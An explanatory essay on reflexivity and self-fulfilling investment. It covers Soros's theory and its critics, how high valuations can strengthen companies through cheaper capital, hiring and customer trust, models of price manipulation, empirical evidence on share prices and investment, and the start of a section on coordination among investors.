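# Self-fulfilling investment in companies expected to win at AI

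## Reflexivity: how beliefs about a market change the market

Investment is self-fulfilling when investors put money into a company because they expect it to win its market, and the money enables it to win. In the ordinary account of investing, a company has good products and good staff, investors notice, and its shares rise. The self-fulfilling account adds that investors' opinions also affect the company. Whether that effect can decide who wins matters for companies that build artificial intelligence, because they spend heavily years before they can show a profit and so depend on what investors expect. It would matter even more for a business run by an AI system, if investors came to think such a business was certain to dominate.

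The hedge fund manager George Soros called this kind of two-way link reflexivity. Beliefs about a situation change the situation, which then changes the beliefs.

### Shares, valuations and the price of money

A share is a slice of ownership in a company, with a claim on the same slice of its profits. Multiplying the share price by the number of shares gives the company's valuation, the implied value of the whole company. Shares in large companies trade on an exchange every day. Shares in a young company usually do not, so its valuation comes from its latest funding round, when it created new shares and sold them to investors at an agreed price.

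Suppose a young company raises $20 million at a valuation of $100 million, including the new money. The investors receive 20% of the company, and the founders' share falls from 100% to 80%. This fall in the existing owners' percentage is called dilution. If investors had thought better of the company and valued it at $400 million, the founders would have given up only 5% for the same $20 million. A company's cost of capital is the return it must offer, or the share of itself it must give up, to raise money. The investors' higher opinion would have cut that cost to a quarter, even though the company itself was no different.

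A company's fundamentals are what it can earn over time from its products, people and assets, as distinct from its share price. Textbooks treat a valuation as an estimate of these fundamentals. But if investors' opinion of a company can lower its cost of capital, that opinion can change what the company can build and whom it can hire, so the valuation can also affect the fundamentals.

### Soros's account

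Soros gave the mature version of the theory in a 2013 essay for a special issue of the *Journal of Economic Methodology*. The theory's first proposition, fallibility, is that people who take part in a situation never understand it perfectly, and their overall view of it is biased, inconsistent or both. The second, reflexivity, is that these imperfect views influence the situation because people act on them. Soros thinks reflexivity could not exist without fallibility.

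Beliefs and markets affect each other through two functions of thinking. In the cognitive function, people try to understand the world, and the world shapes their beliefs. In the manipulative function, they act on those beliefs to change the world to their own advantage. People who do both at once have a harder time checking their beliefs against the facts than a pure observer would, because their beliefs partly produce those facts. Soros (2010), in *The Soros Lectures*, contrasts the statements "It is raining" and "This is a revolutionary moment". Opinions about rain don't affect the weather, but the truth of the statement about revolution depends on what people do after hearing it. "This company will dominate its market" is much more like the statement about revolution.

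Soros rejects the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices accurately reflect all available information and that markets tend towards a balance. Behavioural economists, who study investors' systematic mistakes, reject it too. In the lecture *Financial Markets*, Soros (2009) objected that they cover only half of the process, because they explain how investors come to misprice a company but not how the wrong price then affects the company.

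Reflexivity usually has little effect. Soros distinguishes negative feedback, which brings people's views and the facts closer together, from positive feedback, which reinforces a movement already under way and drives views and facts further apart. Negative feedback is more common. In an earlier talk, *The Theory of Reflexivity* (1994), Soros admitted that he had overstated the case in his first book, and said that reflexivity is significant precisely because it occurs only now and then.

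When positive feedback does take hold, Soros expects a boom and then a bust. He argues that every bubble combines a real trend with a misconception about it. In a property boom, the trend is easier credit, and the misconception is that lending does not affect the value of the property that secures the loans. Freer lending pushes up property values and fewer borrowers default, which makes the loans look safer than they are, so banks relax their standards again.

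At first, earnings improve and few people notice. Then investors recognise the trend, their expectations reinforce it, and prices rise faster. At some point earnings or expectations falter, and some booms end there. If the trend survives this test, investors are more convinced than before, and a later setback in earnings no longer shakes them. The gap between expectations and results then widens until results cannot sustain the expectations and people recognise their mistake.

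Prices do not have to fall at that moment. Soros describes a twilight period in which people keep taking part in the boom though they no longer believe in it. His example is Chuck Prince, the former head of the bank Citigroup, who said that as long as the music is playing, you have to dance. Eventually the trend turns down and prices lose their last support. The crash is steeper than the rise because investors who bought with borrowed money have to sell. Investors then become too pessimistic, earnings steady, and prices recover some of the loss.

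Soros claims to know the order of these stages but not their length or strength, and his model does not show in advance whether a boom will survive a given test. For example, he thought the emerging-market crisis of 1997–98 was the end of a long credit expansion, and he was about ten years early. He also does not think a bubble needs foolish investors. He told his audience, "When I see a bubble forming I rush in to buy", and denied that this was irrational.

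Soros credits earlier writers with parts of this idea. The sociologist Robert K. Merton, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), described a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it come true. His example was a bank run, in which depositors who think the bank will fail all withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. The economist John Maynard Keynes, in *The general theory of employment, interest and money* (1936), compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and do best by guessing which faces the other readers will choose. Keynes argued that it makes no sense to pay 25 for an investment you believe is worth 30 if you also expect the market to value it at 20 in three months.

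Merton's depositors cause the bank failure they fear, whereas the choices of Keynes's readers affect who wins the prize but don't make any face prettier. For an investment boom to be self-fulfilling, investors have to guess at one another's opinions, as Keynes's readers do, and those opinions have to change the company, as the depositors' fears change the bank.

### The conglomerate example

Soros's favourite example is the boom of the late 1960s in conglomerates, companies that grew by buying other companies, often in unrelated industries. They did this by issuing new shares at an inflated price and using them to raise earnings per share, a method Soros calls equity leveraging. The example below uses invented round numbers.

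Company A earns 100 a year and has 100 shares, so its earnings per share are 1. Investors expect it to grow fast, so they pay 20 for a share, or 20 times earnings, which values the company at 2,000. Company B also earns 100 a year, but investors expect little of it and value it at 1,000, or 10 times earnings. A buys B by creating 50 new shares, worth 1,000 at the current price, and giving them to B's owners. The merged company earns 200 and has 150 shares, so earnings per share have risen from 1 to 1.33, although neither business sells more or makes its products more cheaply.

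The gain comes entirely from the high share price. If A's shares had traded at 10, A would have had to issue 100 of them to pay for B, and earnings per share would have stayed at 1, with 200 of earnings spread over 200 shares. But investors who watch only earnings per share see the growth they hoped for. If they keep paying 20 times earnings, the share price rises to 26.67 and the merged company is valued at 4,000, against 3,000 for the two companies apart. The next purchase then takes fewer shares. The table shows A making three purchases, each of a company like B.

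| | Earnings | Shares | Earnings per share | Growth | Price at 20 times earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | | 20.00 |
| After one purchase | 200 | 150 | 1.33 | 33% | 26.67 |
| After two | 300 | 187.5 | 1.60 | 20% | 32.00 |
| After three | 400 | 218.75 | 1.83 | 14% | 36.57 |

Each purchase of the same size raises earnings per share by less than the one before. To keep earnings per share growing by a third every time, A would have to double the size of its target at every step, and eventually it runs out of companies that are large enough and willing. This fits the history of the conglomerates. Soros dates the reversal to when Leasco, one of them, failed to take over a large New York bank. Afterwards share prices fell, problems that the acquisitions had hidden came to light, and earnings collapsed. The president of another conglomerate, Ogden Corporation, told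 Soros that he had "no audience to play to."

As Soros points out, the investors mistakenly treated the growth in earnings per share as if it were unrelated to the issuing of shares that produced it.

Suppose, going one step beyond his example, that after the first purchase investors see through the scheme and pay only 10 times earnings for every company. A's shares drop to 13.33. Its original shareholders are still better off than if A had never bought B, because their shares would then have dropped to 10. B's former owners lose, because they gave up a company worth 1,000 for 50 shares now worth 667. The inflated price moved a third of B's value to A's owners and created no new value. The example therefore shows that a high valuation can raise earnings per share, the number investors were watching, but not that it can make a business better at what it does. For that, the company would have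 to spend the money it can raise cheaply on something productive, such as engineers or factories. Economists have since built formal models of this possibility.

### Forecast, self-fulfilling expectation or bubble

Suppose confident investors value a young company at 10 billion dollars and are putting large sums into it. At least three different things could be happening.

The investors may simply have forecast correctly that the company would be worth 10 billion even with ordinary financing.

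The valuation may instead rest on a self-fulfilling expectation, a belief that comes true only because people act on it. In that case, the company would have been worth 2 billion with ordinary financing, but the high valuation let it raise money cheaply. The money brought in staff and customers, who made the company worth 10 billion.

Or it may be a speculative bubble, in which the price is higher than expected earnings justify because buyers hope to sell to someone else. Suppose the company is worth 2 billion and no amount of investment could make it worth more than 3 billion. Most of the buyers plan to sell before anyone finds this out.

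Under Merton's definition, a self-fulfilling expectation begins false and becomes true, whereas the belief behind a correct forecast is true from the start and the belief that would justify a bubble's price is false and stays false. Shaikh (2013), in *On the role of reflexivity in economic analysis*, draws a related distinction between the path people expect, the path events take, and the underlying fundamentals, and reads Soros as saying that each can diverge from the next for a considerable time. Mixed cases are probably common. If cheap money raises the company's underlying value from 2 billion to 6 billion while its valuation stands at 10 billion, the expectation has partly fulfilled itself and the remaining 4 billion is a bubble.

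A company's later success largely rules out a bubble, but it cannot distinguish a correct forecast from a self-fulfilling expectation, because the company succeeds in both cases. Distinguishing them requires knowing how the company would have done without the enthusiasm. The closest substitute is a comparison with similar companies that received less money for reasons unrelated to their quality, such as a backer being short of cash that year or a funding round falling just after a stock market slump. If the richly funded companies do no better than these, the investors were forecasting. If they do much better, the money caused at least part of their success. The order of events is weaker evidence. If the expectation was self-fulfilling, the valuation should rise first and then bring in new staff, customers and cheaper contracts.

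To detect a bubble, one has to exclude any earnings that the share price itself produced. For a conglomerate, that means examining each subsidiary's profits separately, year by year, and ignoring the total. Buyers' motives are also evidence. Keynes's reasoning works in reverse too, so an investor may pay 25 for a share worth 20 if they expect the market to pay 30 soon. A market full of such buyers suggests a bubble but doesn't prove one, since people can buy for bad reasons into a company that turns out well.

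Soros writes much more about bubbles than about expectations that come true and stay true. In 1994 he argued that a self-reinforcing process is bound to become unsustainable. In his 2013 essay he explained that people's views would end up so far from reality that they would have to recognise them as unrealistic. This argument assumes that reality lags behind belief. If a company catches up with what investors expected of it, they no longer have a misconception to recognise, and the argument no longer implies a reversal. Soros also accepts in the 2013 essay that people's actions can change reality to match their perceptions. His theory therefore allows for a company that becomes a lasting winner because investors thought it would, but he hardly examines that case.

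Expectations can also be self-defeating. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) starts from the fact that people who hear a prediction may change their behaviour in pursuit of their own goals, and so affect whether the prediction comes true. If everyone expects a company to dominate, its customers may look for a second supplier and its rivals may join forces, so it may fail to dominate.

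### Objections

Several contributors to the 2013 special issue doubted that Soros had added much to economics. In *Reflexivity and Equilibria*, Guala (2013) argues that standard theory can already describe such feedback loops. It has models with multiple equilibria, in which more than one outcome is stable depending on what people expect, and models of informational cascades, in which people copy those who acted before them. Guala thinks economists lack the information needed to identify the equilibria and the tipping points between them. In *Reflexivity unpacked* (2014), a London School of Economics paper, Richard Bronk similarly breaks Soros's theory into components that other scholars had already analysed well.

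Soros grants that his critics are right to call the idea obvious, "but only up to a point", and he finds it interesting that economists ignored something so obvious. Others defend him more convincingly. Davis (2013), in *Soros's Reflexivity Concept in a Complex World*, credits him with a real analytical step, which was to join the cognitive and manipulative functions by a pair of feedback loops. Beinhocker (2013), in *Reflexivity, complexity, and the nature of social science*, adds that the standard models contain two-way feedback but assume away the limits on what people can know. Who had the idea first matters little to anyone asking whether investment makes companies succeed, and Guala's objection is closer to an offer of better tools. Guala also concedes a good deal, because if neither investors nor economists can locate the tipping points, they are in much the position Soros describes.

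The charge that the theory is hard to test is more serious. If every setback in a boom is either a test that the boom survives or the turning point, and nobody can tell which until afterwards, very little could count against the theory. Soros partly agrees, and calls both his own theory and the efficient market hypothesis pseudo-scientific by the standard of Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. Cross, Hutchinson and colleagues (2013), in *Reflections on Soros*, point to a further difficulty, which philosophers call the Duhem–Quine problem. A prediction always rests on several assumptions, so its failure does not show which of them was wrong. For example, an investor who loses money betting against a bubble may have been wrong that there was a bubble, or wrong only about when it would burst.

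Beinhocker replies that forecasting differs from prediction. Darwin could not forecast how any species would evolve, but his theory implied that rocks from before the Cambrian period should contain fossils, and scientists found them a century later. Beinhocker argues that Soros, similarly, cannot say when a crash will come but does predict that bubbles pass through particular phases, which the historical record appears to support. The distinction is sound, but the phases are defined loosely enough to fit many price charts, and Soros himself says that actual booms rarely follow his model exactly.

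Laboratory experiments give a sharper test. Hommes (2013), in *Reflexivity, Expectations Feedback and almost Self-fulfilling Equilibria*, reviews several in which six participants forecast the price of an asset again and again, while the price itself depends on their average forecast. In one pair of experiments the rule was

price = 60 ± (20/21) × (average forecast − 60),

plus a small random shock. With either sign, 60 is the only price that exactly confirms the forecasts behind it. With the minus sign an average forecast of 30 produces a price of about 89, an error nobody can overlook, and the groups soon settled at 60. With the plus sign the same forecast produces a price of about 31, so that the forecasters seem to have been nearly right and have little reason to think again. In one such market, Hommes reports, participants converged within two or three rounds on a price around 30, half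 the correct one. In a separate experiment, modelled on a stock market, participants had all the information they needed to work out that the asset was worth 60. One group drove the price above 900 before it reached the experimenters' ceiling of 1,000 and crashed.

These results are strong evidence against the view that individual mistakes cancel out. But they cover only half of Soros's loop. The experimenters fixed the asset's underlying value at 60, so enthusiasm could not raise it. The experiments therefore show that beliefs can move prices, but they leave open whether prices affect companies, as self-fulfilling investment requires.

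Soros's claim that reflexivity sets the social sciences apart from the natural sciences held up worst under criticism. Notturno (2013), in *Soros and Popper*, agrees that economists have neglected reflexivity but doubts that it is exclusive to social science or needs its own scientific method. Beinhocker proposes a definition that does not mention humans. It requires agents that pursue goals, perceive and act on their surroundings, and revise their internal model of how those surroundings work, in a setting complex enough to make learning difficult. A thermostat does not qualify because its rule never changes, but Beinhocker thinks hedge funds' automated trading programs arguably do. Soros accepted much of this in a postscript to his essay, so the theory can apply to investors or managers that are not human.

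Bronk's main complaint is that Soros says every bubble contains a misconception but has little to say about how so many people come to hold the same one. Bronk argues that under uncertainty people lean on shared stories and mental models, which spread through rhetoric, power, emotional contagion and talk of "best practice". Markets become unstable when too few participants think differently enough to spot what does not fit. Hommes's laboratory results partly answer the complaint. His participants could not talk to each other or see each other's forecasts, yet they converged on the same wrong price simply by watching the price move, so people can evidently make the same error without sharing a story. But those participants had only one asset to think about, while investors choose among thousands of companies. Bronk's objection still holds for that choice, because a rising price can hold a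 crowd together once it has formed but does not explain why it formed around one company and not its rival.

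## How a high valuation makes a company stronger

When one investor buys a listed company's shares from another, the money goes to the seller, not the company. *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (Bond, Edmans and Goldstein, 2012) points out that most stock market trading is of this kind. A high share price can therefore strengthen a company only if it changes how people who deal with the company or work there behave. New investors may accept a smaller stake for their money, staff may accept shares in place of cash, lenders and customers may trust the company more, and its managers may become bolder.

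### Cheaper money

A higher valuation lets a company raise the same money with less dilution. When a company raises an amount I at a valuation V, measured before the money arrives, its existing owners give up a fraction I/(V + I) of the company. To raise 10 million dollars, they give up 10% at a prior valuation of 90 million, but 20% at 40 million. The difference compounds over several rounds, so the original owners still hold 73% after three rounds at 10% each, but only 51% after three at 20%.

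The owners could also use the higher valuation to raise more money. If they give up 20% of the company, they can raise 22.5 million at a prior valuation of 90 million, compared with 10 million at a prior valuation of 40 million.

A high valuation makes a company stronger only if the better terms lead it to raise and spend money that it would otherwise have done without. If it raises 10 million either way, it has the same 10 million in the bank, and the high valuation only moves wealth from the new investors to the old owners. For example, if a company worth 40 million sells a tenth of itself for 10 million, it is then worth 50 million. The new investors paid 10 million for a stake worth 5 million, and the old owners gained the other 5 million.

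Baker, Stein and Wurgler (2003), in *When Does the Market Matter?*, work out when this happens. In their model a company chooses how much to invest, K, and how much new equity to sell, e, so as to maximise

f(K)/(1 + r) − K + δe.

Here f(K) is what the investment pays back later, r is the discount rate, and δ is the fraction by which the market overprices the shares (negative if it underprices them). The company can borrow a fraction D of what it invests and must fund the rest from its own wealth or by selling new shares.

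Mispricing changes how much a company invests only if its shares are underpriced and it has too little cash. If its shares are overpriced, the company sells as many as it can, but it still invests only up to the point where the last dollar just earns back its cost, and it keeps the rest as cash. If its shares are underpriced and it has plenty of cash, it sells no shares and invests the same amount. If it has to sell underpriced shares to pay for a project, it requires a present value of at least 1 − δ(1 − D) for each dollar invested. When the shares are underpriced by 30% (δ = −0.3) and the company cannot borrow (D = 0), it turns down every project that returns less than $1.30 on the dollar. If it can borrow half the cost (D = 0.5), the hurdle drops to $1.15.

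In this model, a better opinion among investors removes an obstacle to investment, but enthusiasm beyond that point doesn't increase investment further. This result depends on the company being free to hold spare cash. Baker and colleagues note that if investors expect a company to use the money, overpriced shares do lead to more spending, for example on takeovers.

Extra spending is not always useful. Polk and Sapienza (2009), in *Stock Market and Corporate Investment*, looked at periods when investors paid a premium for companies that invested unusually heavily. Companies that were already overinvesting spent even more in those periods, and their shares then did particularly badly.

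### Shares as payment

A highly valued company can also pay employees in shares while giving up less of its ownership. Suppose an engineer wants a million dollars' worth of shares to join. That is 0.1% of a company valued at a billion dollars, but 0.4% of one valued at 250 million. The first company can therefore hire four such engineers with the same dilution as the second hiring one. The engineers carry the risk, since their shares will be worth less if the valuation turns out to be too high.

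A high share price also helps a company buy others, as the conglomerates of the 1960s showed, and even a brief rise can have a lasting effect. When a company pays for a takeover in shares, the two sides often set the number in advance, based on share prices over a period that is usually several weeks long. According to a 2012 post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, a buyer that lifts its share price during that period, even temporarily, hands over fewer shares and so reduces the true cost of the takeover.

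A high share price also protects a company from takeover. Bond and colleagues describe an earlier study, by two of them and Wei Jiang, of mutual funds that had to sell shares because their investors were withdrawing money. The sales pushed down share prices for reasons unrelated to the companies, which then became more likely to receive a takeover bid.

### Lenders, customers, staff and suppliers

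Credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, consider share prices, and their grades affect how much a company can borrow. Lenders also have a more direct reason to care about a company's valuation, because a highly valued company can sell a few new shares to repay a loan if its business disappoints.

Customers and suppliers mostly want to know whether the company will still exist in five years. A hospital that installs a new records system depends on the seller for updates and repairs, and a parts maker that builds a production line for one customer loses its investment if that customer fails. Most of them can't judge the company's finances, but they can look up its share price.

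*Feedback from Stock Prices to Cash Flows* (Subrahmanyam and Titman, 2001) models how a company's share price can affect its value. The model assumes that the price reveals information about the company, that customers, employees and suppliers base their decisions on it, and that each group's decision makes the company more attractive to the others. Under these assumptions, a fairly small move in the share price can set off a cascade that changes the company's value substantially. Suppose a rise in the price persuades ten more customers that a software company will last. Those ten make it worthwhile for an outside firm to write add-ons for the software, and the add-ons bring in forty customers who never looked at the share price.

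A high valuation can bring a company resources even when the valuation is wrong. Terovitis and Vladimirov (2023), in *How Financial Markets Create Superstars*, give the example of Wirecard, a German payments company with fraudulent accounts. While its share price climbed, Wirecard doubled its staff between 2016 and 2019, borrowed €150 million from Deutsche Bank and raised €900 million from the investor SoftBank, even though the *Financial Times* had been publishing articles about its accounting since 2015. Terovitis and Vladimirov suggest that Tesla's very high share price arguably helped it attract the money and people that turned a carmaker with years of production problems into a leading company. Unlike Wirecard, Tesla had a business that could make good use of those resources.

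### What managers learn from the share price

Bond and colleagues argue that managers can learn about their own company from people who trade its shares, even if those traders know less than the managers overall, as long as they know something the managers don't. A manager planning a takeover knows the company's costs better than any outsider, but may know less about the target, the industry or general demand, and the share price combines the views of many traders. Managers whose pay depends on the share price also have a reason to respond to it even if they learn nothing from it. Some may also treat the price as an anchor without good reason.

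Coca-Cola, for example, may have rejected a takeover because its share price fell. On 20 November 2000 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the soft drinks company was in talks to buy the food company Quaker Oats. Coca-Cola's shares fell 8% that day and 2% the next, and the board then rejected the deal. The shares rose 8% the day after the rejection. According to Bond and colleagues, a larger study by Luo (2005) found that companies are much more likely to cancel a takeover after a bad market reaction when the deal is still reversible and investors plausibly know something the managers do not.

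Anyone who had bet against Coca-Cola because the deal was bad would have been right about the deal but lost money. *Feedback Effects, Asymmetric Trading, and the Limits to Arbitrage* (Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang, 2015) builds a theory on this. In the model, a manager wants to maximise the company's value but doesn't know whether conditions are good or bad, and can expand, cut back or do nothing. A large trader, such as a hedge fund, may be present and know the answer. Other people trade at random, and a dealer who sees only the total of all orders sets the price.

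In a made-up example, a company is worth 100 without its new project, and a fund knows that the project would destroy 10 of that value. The fund can sell the shares short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later. If it sells at 97 and the project goes ahead, the shares fall to 90 and the fund makes 7. But if its selling alarms the manager into cancelling the project, the shares return to 100 and the fund loses 3. If the fund instead knows that the project would add 10, it buys at 103, and its buying encourages the manager to go ahead. The shares rise to 110 and the fund makes 7. The manager's correct decision therefore helps a fund that has bought shares but hurts one that has sold them short.

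Edmans and colleagues show that, for some values of the model's parameters, the trader buys on good news and doesn't trade on bad news in the only equilibrium. The dealer knows this, but can't tell a trader who is holding back because of bad news from one who isn't there, and so lowers the price only a little. Bad news therefore enters prices more slowly than good news. Managers who rely on the price go ahead with some projects they should have dropped, even though they have no selfish reason to.

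In this theory, the asymmetry exists only if a trader is large enough, and its trades informative enough, to change the manager's decision. The theory is hard to test directly because nobody can observe the trades that a well-informed fund decided not to make. Still, it gives a reason why the price of a much-admired company may be slow to reflect its problems even when some investors know about them.

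Expectations also affect how much research traders do. In the model in *Incentives for information production in markets where prices affect real investment* (Dow, Goldstein and Guembel, 2017), traders pay to research a project and profit only if the company carries it out, since otherwise the research has no bearing on what the shares are worth. When a project's prospects worsen a little, fewer traders study it. The manager then learns less from the market and becomes less likely to invest, which gives traders even less reason to do research. Beyond a certain point, a small decline makes research stop altogether, and investment and the company's value collapse. When everyone expects a company to expand, traders study its plans closely, and its managers get better guidance than those of a rival whose prospects are in doubt. Dow and colleagues point out that this is the reverse of what would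 be best for society, because information is most useful when a project is borderline.

### Trading to move the price

Khanna and Sonti (2004), in *Value creating stock manipulation*, study traders who buy shares to raise a company's share price and thereby make the company more valuable. In their model, a higher price lets the company buy larger targets with its shares and signals better prospects to its managers. A trader who already owns many shares may therefore buy more despite discouraging private news, provided that earlier buying by others suggests the company's prospects are good. The purchase raises the price, which makes the company more valuable, and the trader gains on the shares already held. Khanna and Sonti assume this link from price to value rather than deriving it from anyone's decisions.

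Goldstein and Guembel (2008), in *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices*, derive profitable manipulation from a model and find that it is destructive. In the model, a company is deciding on a project that is equally likely to turn out well or badly. A trader may or may not know how it will turn out, and can trade in two rounds before the company decides.

Suppose the company's other assets are worth 100 and the project is equally likely to add 30 or lose 10, so on average it adds 10. The shares trade at around 110. A trader who knows nothing about the project sells short, then sells more to drive the price down. The managers take the falling price as a sign that somebody has bad news about the project, and they cancel it. The company is now worth 100, and the trader buys the shares back at a profit. The trader doesn't need any information about the project, because the short selling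 itself causes the loss in value. The strategy works best when the project is not obviously good, when its outcome is very uncertain, and when managers expect to learn something useful from the market.

In the same model, a trader who buys without information doesn't profit. At best, the buying leads managers to invest when they shouldn't, which lowers the value of the shares the trader has bought. Companies have some defence against short sellers. In the model in *Price Informativeness and Corporate Investment*, where trading affects a company's access to capital, managers can curb manipulation by buying back the company's shares, which signals what they know.

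Terovitis and Vladimirov reverse the result about buyers by changing who reacts to the share price. Unlike the company in Goldstein and Guembel's model, theirs has no money to pay for the project. It needs outsiders, such as engineers or investors, who judge it by its share price and take part of their reward in shares or performance pay.

Suppose a team of engineers could earn 30 elsewhere. At a good company they have a 75% chance of creating something worth 100, and at a poor one a 25% chance. If both companies have the same high share price and the engineers cannot tell them apart, they estimate their chance at 50% and ask for 60 if they succeed. The good company then in effect subsidises the poor one. It expects to pay 45 and keep 30, while the poor one expects to pay 15 and keep 10, even though the engineers produce only 25 there on average, less than they could have earned elsewhere.

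This subsidy limits what speculators lose if they push up the price of a company that turns out to be poor, so buying without information can be profitable overall. They don't need to own shares beforehand or sell out quickly. The strategy only works if the outsiders' pay depends on the company's value, the market is neither very optimistic nor very pessimistic, and the company is moderately transparent. If outsiders are already enthusiastic, prices are too high for speculators to profit, and if they are very pessimistic, no price will persuade them.

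A similar trick is possible at private companies, where investors can agree to an inflated valuation if their contract gives them extra rights, hidden from staff, to the company's money. In all these cases, the favoured company gets stronger partly at the expense of better ones.

### Feedback strength

Together these channels determine a company's feedback strength, g, which is how much its underlying value rises for each unit by which its valuation rises. Suppose investors become more enthusiastic and the valuation goes up by 10. Cheaper money, better staff and more customers add 10g to the underlying value. Investors notice the improvement and raise the valuation by another 10g, which adds 10g² to the underlying value, and so on. If T is the total rise in the valuation, it consists of the first 10 plus everything that feeds back, so

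T = 10 + gT, which gives T = 10/(1 − g) when g is below 1.

| | g = 0.2 | g = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First rise in valuation | 10 | 10 |
| Total after one round of feedback | 12 | 18 |
| Total after two | 12.4 | 24.4 |
| Total after three | 12.48 | 29.52 |
| Final rise in valuation | 12.5 | 50 |
| Final rise in underlying value | 2.5 | 40 |

When feedback is weak, most of the rise in valuation comes from the original enthusiasm, while strong feedback makes the company worth 40 more than before. In both cases the valuation rises by 10 more than the underlying value, and this gap equals the first burst of enthusiasm. As long as g stays the same and below 1, enthusiasm alone never raises the company's value enough to fully justify its valuation. If the first 10 was a response to a genuine improvement, such as a product worth 10, the valuation rises by the same total but there is no gap.

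When g is exactly 1, every round adds another 10, and when it is above 1, every round is bigger than the last. In both cases the total has no finite limit, so the formula no longer applies.

No company grows without limit, so g must eventually fall. One reason is that a company funds its best projects first, and later ones earn less. Once it makes a profit, it can also pay for its own investments, so the price at which it could sell new shares matters less. The benefit to its reputation is limited too. A valuation of a billion dollars may persuade a cautious customer that a start-up will survive, but another billion makes no difference to a company that nobody expects to fail.

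A falling g can also let an expectation come fully true. Suppose a company is worth $2 billion when investors value it at $2 billion. Each further $1 billion of valuation adds $1.5 billion of underlying value until the valuation reaches $6 billion, and only $0.5 billion after that.

| Valuation (billions) | Underlying value (billions) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 8 |
| 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 |
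| 14 | 12 |

At a valuation of 2 billion, the shares are correctly priced, and they can stay there if nobody becomes enthusiastic. But if investors push the valuation to 4 billion, the company becomes worth 5 billion, so even a sceptic who cares only about fundamentals should buy. Buying then raises both the valuation and the underlying value until they are equal again at 10 billion. If enthusiasm pushes the valuation up to 14 billion, the company is worth 12 billion, six times its starting value, but buyers overpay by 2 billion.

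The arithmetic leaves out time. Investors can change their minds in a day, but turning money into a factory or a research team takes years. A company can therefore lose its high valuation before the feedback has made it stronger. The formula also applies to falls in valuation, so strong feedback makes a company more fragile if customers, staff and lenders leave as readily as they came.

### Measuring the effect

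Economists have measured parts of g, but nobody has measured the whole. Baker and colleagues used 52,101 annual observations of listed companies between 1980 and 1999. They sorted the companies into five groups by how much they were likely to depend on selling new shares, using an index that gives high scores to companies with little cash, low cash flow, low dividends and a lot of debt. Within each group, they estimated how capital spending, as a fraction of the company's assets, varied with Q, which is roughly the company's market value divided by the value of its assets in its accounts. They controlled for cash flow and for fixed differences between companies and between years.

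A rise of 1 in Q was associated with extra capital spending of 1.2% of assets in the least dependent group and 3.3% in the most dependent group. For the most dependent group, a rise of one standard deviation in Q (0.93) was therefore associated with extra spending of about 3.1% of assets, a large amount given that the median company in the whole sample spent 6%. The link was also weaker for companies listed for longer, which fits the idea that g falls as companies mature.

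Baker and colleagues divide both capital spending and market value by the company's assets, so their estimates can also be read in dollars. In the most dependent group, an extra dollar of market value was associated with 3.3 cents of extra capital spending the following year. For g to reach even 0.2 in a year through this channel, those 3.3 cents would have to add 20 cents to the company's value, about six times the amount spent. So for ordinary listed companies, capital spending alone probably gives a g far below 1. The estimate is less informative about young companies, because the sample excluded the smallest firms and all unlisted ones, and it doesn't cover the effects of a high price on hiring or customers.

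It is also unclear how much of the link between share prices and investment is causal. Investors may bid up a company's shares because it has good opportunities, and the company may invest for the same reason. Baker and colleagues tried to separate overpricing from good opportunities by looking at share returns over the next three years. Overpriced shares should do badly later, but there is no obvious reason why shares correctly priced for good opportunities should. They found that companies did invest more ahead of poor returns, especially if they depended on issuing new shares.

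Ovtchinnikov and McConnell (2009), in *Capital Market Imperfections and the Sensitivity of Investment to Stock Prices*, found the same pattern in a larger sample of 91,957 observations from 1970 to 2003, but explained it differently. They argue that companies with little cash and a lot of debt may prefer to borrow more, so the index may not measure dependence on new shares. In their data, investment by companies that were probably undervalued was no more sensitive to share prices than investment by those that were probably overvalued, though Baker and colleagues' theory implies that it should be. Companies with high scores on the index also responded more strongly to growth in sales and assets, which do not involve the share price. Poor later returns do not prove that shares were overpriced either, because a company that takes on safer projects can rationally have a higher price now and lower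 returns afterwards.

*Which Firms Follow the Market?* (Bakke and Whited, 2010) separated the price movements that matter for investment from those that don't, and found that mispricing did not affect investment, especially at large firms. Bond and colleagues report that once Bakke and Whited correct for errors in measuring Q, the link between a company's dependence on issuing new shares and its sensitivity to share prices disappears. After the correction, companies still respond more to their share price when it contains more private information. This evidence gives more support to the idea that managers learn from share prices than to the idea that overpriced shares fund investment.

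The clearest evidence that share prices affect companies comes from price changes that had nothing to do with the company. *Real effects of stock underpricing* (Hau and Lai, 2013) uses the financial crisis of 2007–2009, when distressed funds had to sell whatever shares they held. The companies whose share prices fell most because of these sales cut investment and jobs considerably, and the effect came mainly from companies that already had trouble raising money. This is close to the comparison needed to tell a self-fulfilling expectation from a correct forecast, because the funds' troubles pushed the prices down. But it shows only what happens when a price is too low. In the model of Baker and colleagues, an undeserved fall in price can stop a company from investing, while an undeserved rise leaves investment unchanged, so the finding does not show that an inflated price makes a company stronger.

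Dessaint, Foucault and colleagues found in *Noisy Stock Prices and Corporate Investment* (2019) that companies also cut investment when the shares of other firms in the same product market fell for reasons unrelated to the business. The researchers think managers use these prices as a guide to their own opportunities and can't filter out the noise. Even companies with no serious difficulty raising money were affected. The study does not establish that price rises lead companies to invest more. If they do, a high valuation for one company also encourages its competitors to invest, so its lead over them grows by less than its own expansion would suggest.

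## Why each investor's decision depends on the others

Investors usually fund a young company in rounds, seeing how it does before deciding whether to put in more, because nobody can tell at the start whether it will work. Most new ventures fail completely and a few become extremely successful, as Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf point out in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*. Funding in rounds makes early investors depend on later ones. Suppose a battery company needs $10 million to build a prototype and another $90 million for a factory. Whoever pays for the prototype will own part of a company with nothing to sell unless somebody also pays for the factory.

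An investor may turn down a company with an excellent design because they doubt that others will invest. Economists describe such situations, in which each person gains more from an action when more people take it, as having strategic complementarity.

### Ten investors and one project

Suppose ten investors each have $1 million and must decide at the same moment whether to put it into a project. If at least seven do, the project goes ahead and every contributor gets $2 million back. If fewer do, the project fails and the contributors lose their money. Anyone who stays out keeps their $1 million. All ten know these terms, so they have nothing to learn about the project's quality from each other's choices.

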